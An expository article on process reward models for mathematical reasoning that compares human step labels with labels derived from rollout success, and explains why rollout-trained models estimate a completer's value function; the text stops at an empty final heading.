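# Process reward models trained on rollout success: step judgment or outcome supervision?

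## What do outcome supervision and process supervision mean?

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores each step of a written solution, in most research a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts only whether the final answer is correct. Both help tell good solutions from bad ones, either to choose an answer or to train a better language model. This is useful because language models solve hard problems unreliably. A model does better when it writes out its working step by step, but it generates text partly at random, so ten attempts at one problem can give ten different solutions, and one early mistake can spoil every step after it.

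For many mathematics problems, a short program can do part of this by comparing the final answer with a reference answer and ignoring the working. This check takes little compute, and developers train reasoning models on it directly. In "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", as *VeriGate* (2026) describes it, the reward usually depends on the final answer alone. But the check needs a reference answer, which nobody has for a new question, and it gives one bit of information about a solution that may have dozens of steps. A reward model is a learned substitute, usually a language model itself, that takes a solution as input and outputs a score.

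Reward models have two main uses. The simpler is best-of-N, which samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The other is to train the language model that writes the solutions, by rewarding it for high-scoring solutions or steps. Researchers call that language model the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses the next action, which here is the next step. The policy chooses each step based on a prefix, which is the problem plus the steps written so far.

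The ORM came first, and Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) called theirs a verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct, then trained the verifier to predict that label. They noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and are still labelled correct in the training data.

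Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, and a model writes:

1. The numerator and the denominator both contain the digit 6.
2. Cancelling the 6s leaves 1/4.
3. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but step 2 is invalid, since the same trick would turn 13/34 into 1/4. An ORM's training data would still count this as a correct solution. A person labeling the steps for a PRM would pass step 1 and fail step 2. Step 3 is harder to label because it follows correctly from a wrong step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, give this ambiguity as their reason for using the position of the first wrong step as the training target and ignoring later steps.

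### Two meanings of "process"

"Process" can refer to what gets scored or to what the training labels are based on. In the first sense, any model that scores each step is a process reward model, whatever it learned from. In the second, supervision counts as process supervision only if a person or another model judged the step itself.

With human step labels, a model scores each step and learns from a person's judgment of that step. Cobbe and colleagues' early verifier also gives scores throughout a solution, but no one has judged any part of the solution. By default it outputs a score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the training label at every token is whether the whole solution ended in the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues remark that the result can be viewed as a "token-level value function", meaning an estimate, at each point, of how likely the solution is to end well.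 In the 16/64 example, this verifier's training label at step 2 would be "correct".

Published definitions conflict. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), a paper about a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, defines a PRM as a function that cuts a solution into segments and attaches a number to each, which makes an ORM a trivial PRM with one segment. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines the terms by the evidence the learner gets. The learner sees the whole solution in both cases, but process supervision also gives it a label for the validity of each step, while outcome supervision lets it learn about a step's validity only through the final result. In a footnote, Gadetsky and colleagues say they use "PRM" for a judge of step correctness, though some authors use it for a model that estimates the chance of eventual success. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu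 and colleagues, 2025) counts human annotation, automatic labelling and mixtures of the two as process supervision.

The line between process and outcome supervision was already unclear before rollout-trained process reward models (PRMs) appeared. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) observed that a person who rates intermediate steps might be evaluating the steps themselves or deferring to how they turned out. A rollout-trained PRM learns from labels produced by a program instead of a person. The program has a model finish the solution several times from each step (each continuation is a rollout) and counts how many succeed. The PRM scores every step, but all of its labels come from final answers. Whether to call this process supervision matters because the evidence for process supervision comes largely from two studies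 in which people judged the steps.

### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the earlier of the two on GSM8K, with a 70-billion-parameter language model. They showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake. They labeled every step before it "correct" and that step and all later ones "incorrect", so each label indicates whether the solution is free of major mistakes up to and including that step.

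Under their definition, a step is a major mistake if the information in it is incorrect or if the solution could no longer reach the correct answer "without undoing that step". The second condition covers a step that correctly computes 3 + 2 = 5 when the problem calls for 3 × 2. So even this founding set of human labels depends partly on the outcome, though only on whether a correct continuation exists, not on how often a particular model would find one.

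*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which covers solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used a stricter rule. Its annotators marked the earliest false assertion, even if the model later repaired it or it never affected the answer, and they judged the final answer separately. This rule is much closer to the plain meaning of step correctness, which is whether a step is valid given what precedes it, regardless of what follows.

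Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the system gets wrong. Trace error, or reasoning error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. Their most outcome-based system started from a model with five worked examples in its prompt, sampled solutions, kept those with correct final answers, trained on them and repeated. Their basic process-based system learned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. Neither system used a reward model, so "process-based" here means only that people supplied the steps. Both answered test questions by majority vote over 96 samples.

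| System | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on answer checks, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Trained on human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Trained on answer checks, ORM chooses | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Trained on human solutions, ORM chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Trained on human solutions, PRM chooses | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The top two rows show the study's best-known result. Training on outcomes produced right answers at nearly the same rate as training on human reasoning, using a few tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds, but many more of those right answers came from bad reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model calculated 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled 6 to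 get the correct answer, 12.

The bottom two rows bear more directly on reward models, and they are much less decisive. Selecting solutions with the PRM instead of the ORM changed final-answer error by 0.7 percentage points and trace error by 0.9. The trace figures are noisy. Depending on whether one rater or both must mark an error for it to count, the ORM's trace error ranges from 0.6% to 8.3% and the PRM's from 0.5% to 6.5%. The PRM had also learned from outcome labels, because Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 human-labelled solutions to train it on and so started from the finished ORM. The ORM's predictions, in turn, matched the human step labels more often than the outcome labels it was trained on. When they trained policies against the two reward models, the results were again close, with 12.7% final-answer error and 3.4% trace error for the ORM and 12.9% and 3.8% for the PRM.

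The difference may also show least on GSM8K. Wrong steps seldom lead to right answers on problems this easy, as Uesato and colleagues warned, but they do so more often on harder problems. In the annotations for *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution, 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step on GSM8K, compared with 18.8% on the competition problems of the MATH dataset and 51.8% on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH.

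### PRM800K and the case for judged steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) moved to MATH and a far larger set of human labels. They built their main models on GPT-4. They kept the policy fixed, trained only reward models, and compared these by best-of-N.

Their labellers gave each step one of three labels. A neutral step is correct and reasonable in context, and contains only easily verified computations. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. The neutral label covered ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading remark or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. These labels too depend on more than validity, since "progress" and "reasonable" both concern where the solution is heading. The labellers could see the correct final answer, but not a reference solution.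 Counting neutral steps as positive rather than negative changed the headline result by less than a point.

Lightman and colleagues filtered 1,085,590 raw labels to produce the dataset, PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For most of the collection, they ranked fresh samples with their current best PRM and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that had a *wrong* final answer, reasoning that the PRM must have missed a mistake in each. Labellers stopped at the first negative step. As a result, only about 14% of the solutions end correctly. PRM800K contains many mistakes that make the final answer wrong, and presumably far fewer that leave it correct, as in the 16/64 example.

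The PRM learned to predict the label at the end of each step. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities together, which gives the estimated chance that every step is correct and slightly penalises long solutions. They trained the competing ORM on 100 random samples per problem, labelled by checking the final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2024) reports that, on 500 held-out MATH problems with 1,860 samples each, the PRM's choice was correct on 78.2%, the ORM's on 72.4%, and the majority vote on 69.6%. The PRM led at every number of samples tested, and its lead grew as that number rose.

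This seems to contradict the GSM8K result. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since in their own data a small amount of process supervision also performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. But they acknowledge that in their large-scale comparison, the two reward models were trained on different solutions, selected in different ways, and the ORM's set was ten times the size.

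So they ran a smaller and cleaner experiment. Asking people to label everything again several ways would have cost too much, so the large PRM stood in for the human labellers. It supervised reward models built on base models with roughly 200 times less pretraining compute. Every small reward model saw the same solutions, and only the labels differed:

- a verdict on each step from the large PRM, up to the first step it rejected;
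- one verdict on the whole solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- one verdict on the whole solution from final-answer checking.

Training on the step-by-step verdicts gave the highest best-of-500 scores at every dataset size. Among the whole-solution verdicts, those from the large PRM worked noticeably better than those from the answer check. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the large PRM's better handling of solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

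This experiment happens to separate the two meanings of "process". The first and second kinds of label come from the same judge, but the first kind rates each step while the second gives one verdict on the whole solution. The third kind also covers the whole solution, but its verdict comes from checking the answer instead of reading the steps. Both changes made a difference. However, the judge was a model, so its labels included the large PRM's mistakes, and the results were scored only by the final answer of the chosen solution. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues never measured how often the solutions their reward models picked reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

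The experiment did not include a separate label for each step with every label taken from final answers. Lightman and colleagues wrote that there was "no simple way to automate process supervision", but the incentive to find one was strong because step labels needed people who could check mathematics. Uesato and colleagues admitted only 21 of 91 candidates to their annotator pool, then discarded about a fifth of the labelled data because raters disagreed. Harder problems take even longer to label, and *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of human-checked solutions from frontier models, covered just 200 solutions and 1,860 steps. Math-Shepherd, from later in 2023, derived step labels from final answers by having a model finish each partial solution several times and checking the results.

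## How do sampled completions become step labels?

*Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method from programs that play board games. Such a program can estimate how good a Go position is by playing many games onward from it, partly at random, and counting the wins. *Math-Shepherd* applies this to partial solutions of math problems. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimates that potential from rollouts. Wang and colleagues concede that this definition "introduces some degree of noise", much as answer checking does for an ORM, but they found that it still trained a good PRM.

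### The procedure

The method needs a set of problems with reference answers. It runs as follows:

1. A language model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program cuts each solution into steps, often at line breaks.
3. For each step, a model called the completer takes the prefix that ends with that step and continues it to a final answer, N times over.
4. The program compares the N final answers with the reference answer and counts the matches, M.
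5. The program converts M into a label for the step.
6. The reward model trains on the labelled steps.

The label is either soft or hard:

soft label = M / N

hard label = 1 if M ≥ 1, and 0 if M = 0

The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. The hard label records only whether any did.

Training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. If the reward model gives a step the score r, between 0 and 1, and the label is y, the loss for that step is

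−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

and the loss for a solution is the sum over its steps. When y is 1, the loss falls as r rises towards 1, and when y is 0, it falls as r drops towards 0. With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is lowest at r = 0.75, so the same formula works for both kinds of label.

The trained model needs neither rollouts nor a reference answer, so it can score solutions to new problems. Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method for logic questions at about the same time. In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, they give two further reasons to train a model: running rollouts for every step of every solution would take too long, and the counts are noisy enough that a model fitted to many of them may be more reliable than any one count.

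Suppose pens cost £3 each, with 20% off for orders of ten or more, and Maya buys 12 and pays with a £50 note. Her change should be £21.20. A model writes a four-step solution, and the completer continues each prefix eight times. With invented success counts, the labels might look like this:

| Step | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Twelve pens cost 12 × £3 = £36. | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
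| 2. The discount is 20% of £36, which is £7.20. | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3. The discounted price is £36 + £7.20 = £43.20. | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4. The change is £50 − £43.20 = £6.80. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 3 adds the discount instead of subtracting it. The completer carries this mistake through to a wrong answer in seven of the eight rollouts and corrects it in one. One success is enough for a hard label of 1, so the hard labels put the first error at step 4, even though the subtraction there is correct. The soft label drops at step 3, where the mistake is. A person following Uesato and colleagues' rule would have marked both steps 3 and 4 as incorrect.

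Cobbe and colleagues' verifier would be trained to label all four steps "incorrect". The rollout labels are better because they separate the first two steps from the last two. But they do this only by checking more answers, eight for each of the first three prefixes plus the one in step 4, which leaves the completer nothing to continue. No part of the procedure examines whether adding a discount makes sense.

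The hard label also depends on the number of rollouts. If the completer succeeds from some prefix one time in eight, the chance of at least one success in N rollouts is 1 − (7/8)^N, which is about 66% for 8 rollouts and nearly 99% for 32. More rollouts make the soft label more accurate, but they also make the hard label more likely to be 1 for any prefix from which the completer can succeed.

### The Math-Shepherd recipe

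To build their dataset, Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters for one pass over the GSM8K and MATH training problems. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model and removed duplicates. Their completer was LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model they had trained further on MetaMATH, an enlarged collection of training problems. With N = 8, this gave about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The reward models they trained to choose between solutions were much bigger than the completer, at 70 billion parameters for GSM8K and 34 billion for MATH.

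They used hard labels for convenience. With only two labels, they could add two special tokens to the text, meaning "has potential" and "no potential", and train the reward model like any other language model, without altering its architecture. They also tried soft labels and saw no substantial difference in how well the model chose solutions. They checked a sample of the labels by hand. They report gains over an ORM both in choosing among 256 solutions and in training policies.

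Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, arrived at the same method independently. They used Google's PaLM 2 both to write the solutions and to complete them, with soft labels by default. They also applied the method to short Python programs, where passing hidden tests replaces matching a reference answer. They expected the labels to tend to be too low, because the completer can fail even from a good prefix.

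Zihan Wang and colleagues found that whether soft or hard labels work better depends on how step scores are combined into a score for the whole solution. On GSM8K, with a reward model built on LLemma, ranking solutions by their highest-scoring step gave 54.7% accuracy with soft labels and 50.2% with hard labels. Ranking them by their lowest-scoring step gave 51.2% with soft labels and 52.4% with hard labels.

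### The cost of labelling

Labeling takes N rollouts for each step of each solution. Zihan Wang and colleagues' solutions averaged 4.5 steps on GSM8K and 11 on MATH. If Math-Shepherd's 440,000 solutions were about as long, they contain some 3.7 million steps, and eight rollouts from each step make roughly 30 million. An ORM could train on the same solutions without rollouts. Peiyi Wang and colleagues list the computing cost among their method's limitations, though they consider it far lower than the cost of human labels. *Athena* (2025), a paper on reasoning about images, reports that labeling 300,000 samples this way took 20 days on eight GPUs.

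*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, an algorithm designed to get more labels from the same computation. It starts from Lightman and colleagues' view that a PRM needs labels only up to the first mistake. If rollouts succeed from every prefix before the mistake and fail from every prefix after it, binary search can find the mistake without testing every step.

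The algorithm draws rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any succeed, the mistake must come later, and if none do, it probably came earlier. The algorithm then repeats the test in the middle of the remaining half. In Luo and colleagues' illustration, some rollouts succeed after step 4 and some after step 6, but none after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. With eight rollouts per test, this search takes 24 rollouts, compared with 56 for testing steps 1 to 7 in order. For a solution of M steps with k rollouts per test, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM.

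The shortcut works only if the rollouts correctly classify the prefix at each test, an assumption Luo and colleagues state. In the pens example, the search would find six successes at step 2 and one at step 3, then wrongly mark step 4 as the first error. To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues first ran 32 rollouts on each of the 12,000 MATH training problems and dropped the problems where all 32 succeeded or all 32 failed. On a very easy problem the completer can recover from a bad step, and on a very hard one it fails even from a good prefix.

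OmegaPRM also counts any run of consecutive tokens as a step, and its search stops when the remaining piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. Luo and colleagues had noticed that many of Math-Shepherd's steps were not coherent units of reasoning either, and they guessed that a PRM does not require coherent steps. Such steps would make little sense for human labelling, because a person can hardly judge half an equation, but a rollout can start at any point in a solution.

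The other saving comes from keeping the rollouts, which the plain method discards after counting the successes. Every rollout is a full solution, and each one with a wrong answer contains another mistake to find. OmegaPRM stores them in a tree, with the problem at the root and steps as branches, so that solutions with the same beginning share a trunk. To choose which stored rollout to search next, it gives each one the score

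0.5^(1 − s) × 0.9^(length / 500)

where s is the soft label of the prefix the rollout started from and length is in tokens. It then adds a bonus for prefixes it has seldom visited. Leaving the bonus aside, a 250-token rollout scores 0.87 if it started from a prefix with a soft label of 0.875, but only 0.52 if the soft label was 0.125. This steers the search towards wrong answers from promising positions, mistakes that the completer usually avoids. Lightman and colleagues sent their human labellers convincing wrong solutions for much the same reason.

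The tree often holds several next steps after the same prefix, so Luo and colleagues could also train a PRM on comparisons between them. If two rival steps have success rates p and q, the target probability that the first is better is ½(1 + p − q). For success rates of 0.75 and 0.125, that is about 0.81. On a small test set, training on soft labels led to 70.1% of steps being classified correctly, against 64.2% for comparisons and 63.3% for hard labels. They do not explain how they labelled the test set. If those labels also came from rollouts, the result is little evidence of how well the PRM judges steps.

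Luo and colleagues report that the same computing budget produced 200,000 labels with the plain method and 15 million with OmegaPRM, a 75-fold gain. They kept a random 1.5 million for training. The gain is hard to explain by fewer rollouts alone, because OmegaPRM, like the plain method, draws eight each time it tests a prefix. If rollouts take about the same compute in both methods, OmegaPRM should have run only about 200,000 tests. Most of the 15 million labels presumably belong to steps that were never tested directly, for example because a longer prefix had already led to a success.

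A later paper reports a smaller reduction in computation. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) found that mistakes tend to come earlier in solutions to harder problems, so they start the binary search earlier for those problems. They also vary the number of rollouts, starting at 16 and adding more until over ten succeed from the problem alone. Together, these changes cut computation by 64% compared with testing steps in order.

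Fewer rollouts do not always save time. In a tree search, each move depends on the results of earlier ones, so the work is hard to spread across many processors. For this reason, *SCAN* (2025) went back to testing steps in order and stopping at the first one from which no rollout succeeded. It produced 197,000 samples in 374.5 GPU-hours.

### Beyond mathematics

All these methods need problems with reference answers, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, or at least an automatic way to tell success from failure. Where either is available, the method is easy to apply in new settings. *VisualPRM* (2025) applied it to questions about images, with 16 rollouts per step and about 2 million labelled steps. *MASPRM* (2025) used a similar method for systems of several language-model agents, with tree search passing final rewards back to intermediate states.

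An expanded version of the image dataset contains 565,096 solutions and 3,174,394 labelled steps, which at 16 rollouts per step implies about 51 million rollouts. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that only 3.57% of the steps get a hard label of 0 when one success in 16 is enough to pass. They also found that a PRM trained on a tenth of the data was as good as one trained on the full set, when they chose solutions that had both passing and failing steps and whose passing steps had high success rates. The selection uses the rollout results, so it saves training time but not labelling time.

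In software, running the code can replace the reference answer. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, train models to write tests that reveal bugs. A test succeeds if its input makes the buggy program behave differently from a correct one and the model also predicts the correct output. They draw eight rollouts after each reasoning step, but label the step by how the success rate changes. A step passes if the rate after it is at least 0.9 times the rate before it. With only eight rollouts, losing a single success fails the step, since even a fall from eight to seven gives a ratio of 0.875. Step 2 of the pens example would fail too. Gan and colleagues then add step judgment by having another language model assess every step, and they keep only the solutions where it agrees with the rollouts throughout.

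Rollouts can also be used without training a PRM. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with software agents, whose environment can be saved and restored. During training, they return to a few chosen points in a run, have the agent try a different action, and let it continue to the end. The difference between the two final results becomes the credit for the original action. They call these process rewards "free" because the method needs no human labels or trained reward model, though the extra runs still take computing time.

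## Is a reward model trained on these labels a value function?

Whether a rollout succeeds depends on the prefix it starts from and on the model that continues it, called the completer. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected final reward from a position when a particular policy continues from there. A rollout-trained PRM estimates the completer's value function if its labels are soft, and a stretched version of that function if they are hard. An ORM that gives a score after every step also estimates a value function, so the two kinds of model are more similar than their names suggest.

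### Solution writing as a decision process

Reinforcement learning breaks a task into states, actions and rewards. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, apply this scheme to written solutions:

- The state is the prefix.
- The action is the next step.
- The next state is the old prefix with that step added.
- The reward comes at the end, and is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.

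Chance enters only through the policy's choice of steps. Since a solution earns either 1 or 0, its expected reward is simply the probability of a correct answer, as Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out. For a policy π, a prefix s and a next step a, three quantities follow:

V(s) = the probability that π reaches the correct answer from s

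Q(s, a) = the probability that π reaches the correct answer from s if the next step is a

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the value, Q the action value and A the advantage. Adding a step to a prefix makes a longer prefix, so the action value of a step equals the value of the prefix that ends with it. The advantage is how much the step changes the chance of success.

In the pens example, if the soft labels of 0.875, 0.75, 0.125 and 0 are the exact values, the advantages of steps 2, 3 and 4 are −0.125, −0.625 and −0.125. Step 3, which contains the mistake, accounts for most of the drop in value. Over a whole solution, the advantages add up to the final reward minus the value of the bare problem, so they divide the gap between the actual and expected result among the steps.

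### What the labels teach

Let q be the completer's true probability of success from some prefix, and r the score that the reward model gives it. The soft label is M/N, the share of N rollouts that succeed, and on average it equals q. Averaged over many repetitions of the labelling, the cross-entropy loss is therefore

−[q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r)]

If q is the completer's probability of success from a step and r is the model's output, the slope of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to r is −q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r). This is zero only at r = q, where the loss is lowest. A perfectly trained model would therefore output the completer's probability of success, which is the completer's value function. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used squared error on soft labels instead, and the average of that loss is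 also lowest at q.

This result does not depend on the number of rollouts, N, which affects only how widely the labels scatter around q. Their standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)/N). For q = 0.5 and eight rollouts, that is about 0.18, so labels near 0.3 or 0.7 are not unusual. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a model trained to match M/N may overfit to this scatter, and proposes treating the label as a count of M successes in N trials. This alone changes little for a model that outputs a single probability, because when N is the same everywhere, the log-likelihood of the count is the negative cross-entropy multiplied by N, plus a constant. The count adds information when N varies, or when the model also estimates how reliable its score is.

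Hard labels have a different target. The label is 0 only if all N rollouts fail, so

probability of a hard label of 1 = 1 − (1 − q)^N

and cross-entropy training pushes the score towards this probability instead of q.

| Completer's success rate, q | Soft-label target | Hard-label target, N = 8 | Hard-label target, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 30% | 30% | 94% | over 99.9% |
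| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The hard-label target is also a value function, but for a stronger policy. Setlur and colleagues describe a "best-of-K policy", which samples K solutions and returns the one that a verifier ranks highest. With a perfect verifier, it succeeds whenever any of the K solutions is correct, so its success rate is the formula above with K in place of N. A PRM trained on hard labels estimates how often the completer would succeed if it had N attempts from a given prefix and a reference answer to check them against. That policy can't be run on a new problem because there is no reference answer.

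The formula enlarges differences between low success rates and shrinks differences between high ones. With eight rollouts, success rates of 1% and 10% end up 49 points apart, while 30% and 90% end up only 6 points apart. Hard labels therefore mainly separate prefixes that the completer almost never completes successfully from all the others. This looks more like a right-or-wrong judgment, but the dividing line depends on N and on the completer.

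A higher q always gives a higher hard-label target, so perfectly trained soft and hard models would rank any two prefixes the same way. They would also rank whole solutions the same way by their highest or lowest step score. Zihan Wang and colleagues found a 4.5-point gap between soft and hard labels when they ranked solutions by the highest-scoring step, so that gap presumably came from imperfect training.

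Multiplying the step scores has no clear meaning if they are values, because each value already takes the earlier steps into account. Lightman and colleagues could multiply their scores because those estimated step correctness. With values, the ranking of solutions can depend on the type of target. Suppose one solution has steps with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and another has two steps at 0.5. With soft targets, the first solution has the higher product, 0.27 to 0.25, but with hard targets for eight rollouts, the second does, 0.99 to 0.94.

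These derivations assume that the model can give every prefix its own score. A real reward model sees most prefixes only once and has to generalise, so its score is roughly an average of the target over prefixes it cannot distinguish. The score can depend on anything in the text that predicts the completer's success, including sound arithmetic but also the difficulty of the problem or the style of the writing. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics", because a large model writing solutions with a small verifier choosing among them did much better than a small model with a large verifier.

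### The link to outcome reward models

Yu and colleagues proved that an ORM also learns a value function if it is trained like Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, where the label throughout a solution is whether the final answer is right. Suppose that k of the sampled solutions to a problem begin with the same prefix, and c of those end in the right answer. The prefix then appears in the training data c times with the label 1 and k − c times with the label 0. The score that minimizes squared error is c/k, which approaches the policy's probability of success from that prefix as the number of samples grows. The same score minimizes cross-entropy.

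k is usually 1 for all but the shortest prefixes, because sampled solutions soon diverge. The label is then a single draw that equals 1 with probability q. A rollout procedure with N = 1 produces the same kind of label, because the original solution is itself one rollout from each of its prefixes. If the policy that wrote the solutions is also the completer, an ORM trained at every prefix and a PRM trained on soft labels have the same target.

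This helps explain why Uesato and colleagues' ORM agreed with human step labels more often than with the outcome labels it was trained on. When a solution starts correctly and goes wrong later, its early steps carry the outcome label "incorrect", but a person would mark them as correct. The chance of success at those steps may still be high, so an estimate of that chance will often match the person's labels.

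Cobbe and colleagues also compared their verifier, which scores every token, with one that gives a single score at the end of the solution. Theirs learned more slowly at first but eventually did better, while the other soon began to overfit. They suggest that predicting the outcome throughout encourages a model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. If so, some of the benefit of scoring every step does not require a separate label for each step.

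Rollout labels are still less noisy than single-outcome labels, since averaging eight independent rollouts cuts the variance to an eighth. But the same computation could instead produce more solutions for training an ORM. For an 11-step solution, eight rollouts from each unfinished prefix make 80 continuations. If these average half the length of a solution, they take about as much computation as 40 new solutions. We can't tell from the shared target alone which use of the computation is better.

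Rollout labels can also drop partway through a solution, as in the pens example. Because its labels cannot drop within a solution, an ORM can learn where solutions go wrong only by comparing different solutions. At the last step, though, the rollout label is the outcome, so the PRM's final score estimates the same thing as an ORM's.

Finally, the model that completes the rollouts may not be the policy that wrote the steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, for example, the labels reflect LLemma-7B's chances of reaching the correct answer from partial solutions that other models wrote. An ORM trained on the same solutions would estimate those other models' chances of success.

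### One step, several values

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) expresses both the soft and the hard label as functions of the policy that produces the rollouts, so changing that policy can change the label even if the solution stays the same.

Suppose a solution to a geometry problem begins with a valid step, restating the problem in complex numbers. A small completer that handles complex numbers badly might succeed from there 2% of the time and a strong one 95% of the time, so the step's soft-label targets would be 0.02 and 0.95. With eight rollouts, the small completer would give the step a hard label of 1 about 15% of the time, and the strong one would almost always do so.

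The label of an invalid step can vary just as much with the completer. The completer in the pens example corrected the discount mistake in one of eight rollouts. A model that regularly rechecks earlier steps might correct it in seven, which would give the step that adds the discount a soft label of 0.875.

Luo and colleagues dropped problems that were too hard or too easy for their completer. A completer can also be too weak or too strong. Setlur and colleagues warn against measuring progress with the most capable model available, because it may succeed from both good and bad prefixes.

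Values would match the correctness of prefixes only if the completer made no mistakes of its own, never repaired a mistake in the prefix and never reached the right answer by luck from a faulty prefix. The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because a model good enough to avoid mistakes will probably also correct some of those in the prefix. Even with such a completer, every step after the first mistake would have a value of 0, including steps that follow correctly from it.

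When the PRM scores the work of a policy other than the completer, its scores still estimate the completer's chances, so they may be too low for a stronger policy that could finish the solution easily. *SCAN* likewise says that a PRM trained on such labels estimates only the completer's potential to reach the answer.

Some datasets use more than one completer. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba sampled solutions from models of 7 and 72 billion parameters and completed each solution with a model of the same size. The same prefix could then have two different targets, depending on the size of the model that generated it. A reward model given only the text can at best predict their average.

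### The dispute over the name

Zhang and colleagues sharply distinguish PRMs, which judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the solution will succeed. They conclude that rollout labels bring the principles of a value model into PRM training, and they see this as one reason their rollout-trained PRMs found mistakes less reliably than a PRM trained on human labels.

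Their own procedure mixes the two ideas. They discarded every step after the first one with a hard label of 0, reasoning that validity becomes irrelevant once an error has occurred. This makes sense if the labels are judgments of correctness. But a value function would not need this rule, because a completer has a definite chance of success from any prefix, including one that contains an error.

Yu and colleagues accept the distinction but favour value models for guiding the policy as it writes a solution. They use "reward" for a judgment of the steps already written and "value" for an estimate of how the solution may end. A partial solution can be free of errors and still not lead to a correct answer. They acknowledge that people could also judge whether a step is helpful, as Lightman and colleagues' labellers partly did, but this would make labelling even more laborious.

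Other researchers think a PRM should measure the value. *Math-Shepherd* argues that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded outcome, so a step is good if it has the potential to lead there. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) calls its model a "value-based process verifier" and interprets the score as the success rate from the current state.

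Setlur and colleagues question whether correctness is the right target at all, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. They accept that existing rollout-trained PRMs estimate values, but they would reward the advantage instead, because a value combines how good a step is with how likely the prefix before it was to succeed.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses separate labels for step correctness and value. The correctness labels come from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judges each step.

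*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) uses clearer terms: "PRM" and "ORM" describe what a model learns to score, while "process supervision" and "outcome supervision" describe the feedback in the data. The paper notes that the two need not match. In these terms, a rollout-trained PRM is a process reward model that learned from outcome supervision.

The choice of target also determines what counts as an error in the labels. *SCAN* describes the mismatch between rollout labels and step correctness as noise caused by the completer's limitations. But if the target is the completer's value, soft labels have only sampling error, which more rollouts reduce. If the target is step correctness, the labels also have an error that more rollouts will not remove. A valid step from which the completer succeeds 20% of the time will have a soft label close to 0.2 even after a million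 rollouts. Its hard label will almost certainly be 1, but so will that of an invalid step that the completer occasionally repairs.

### Do step labels carry more information than outcomes?

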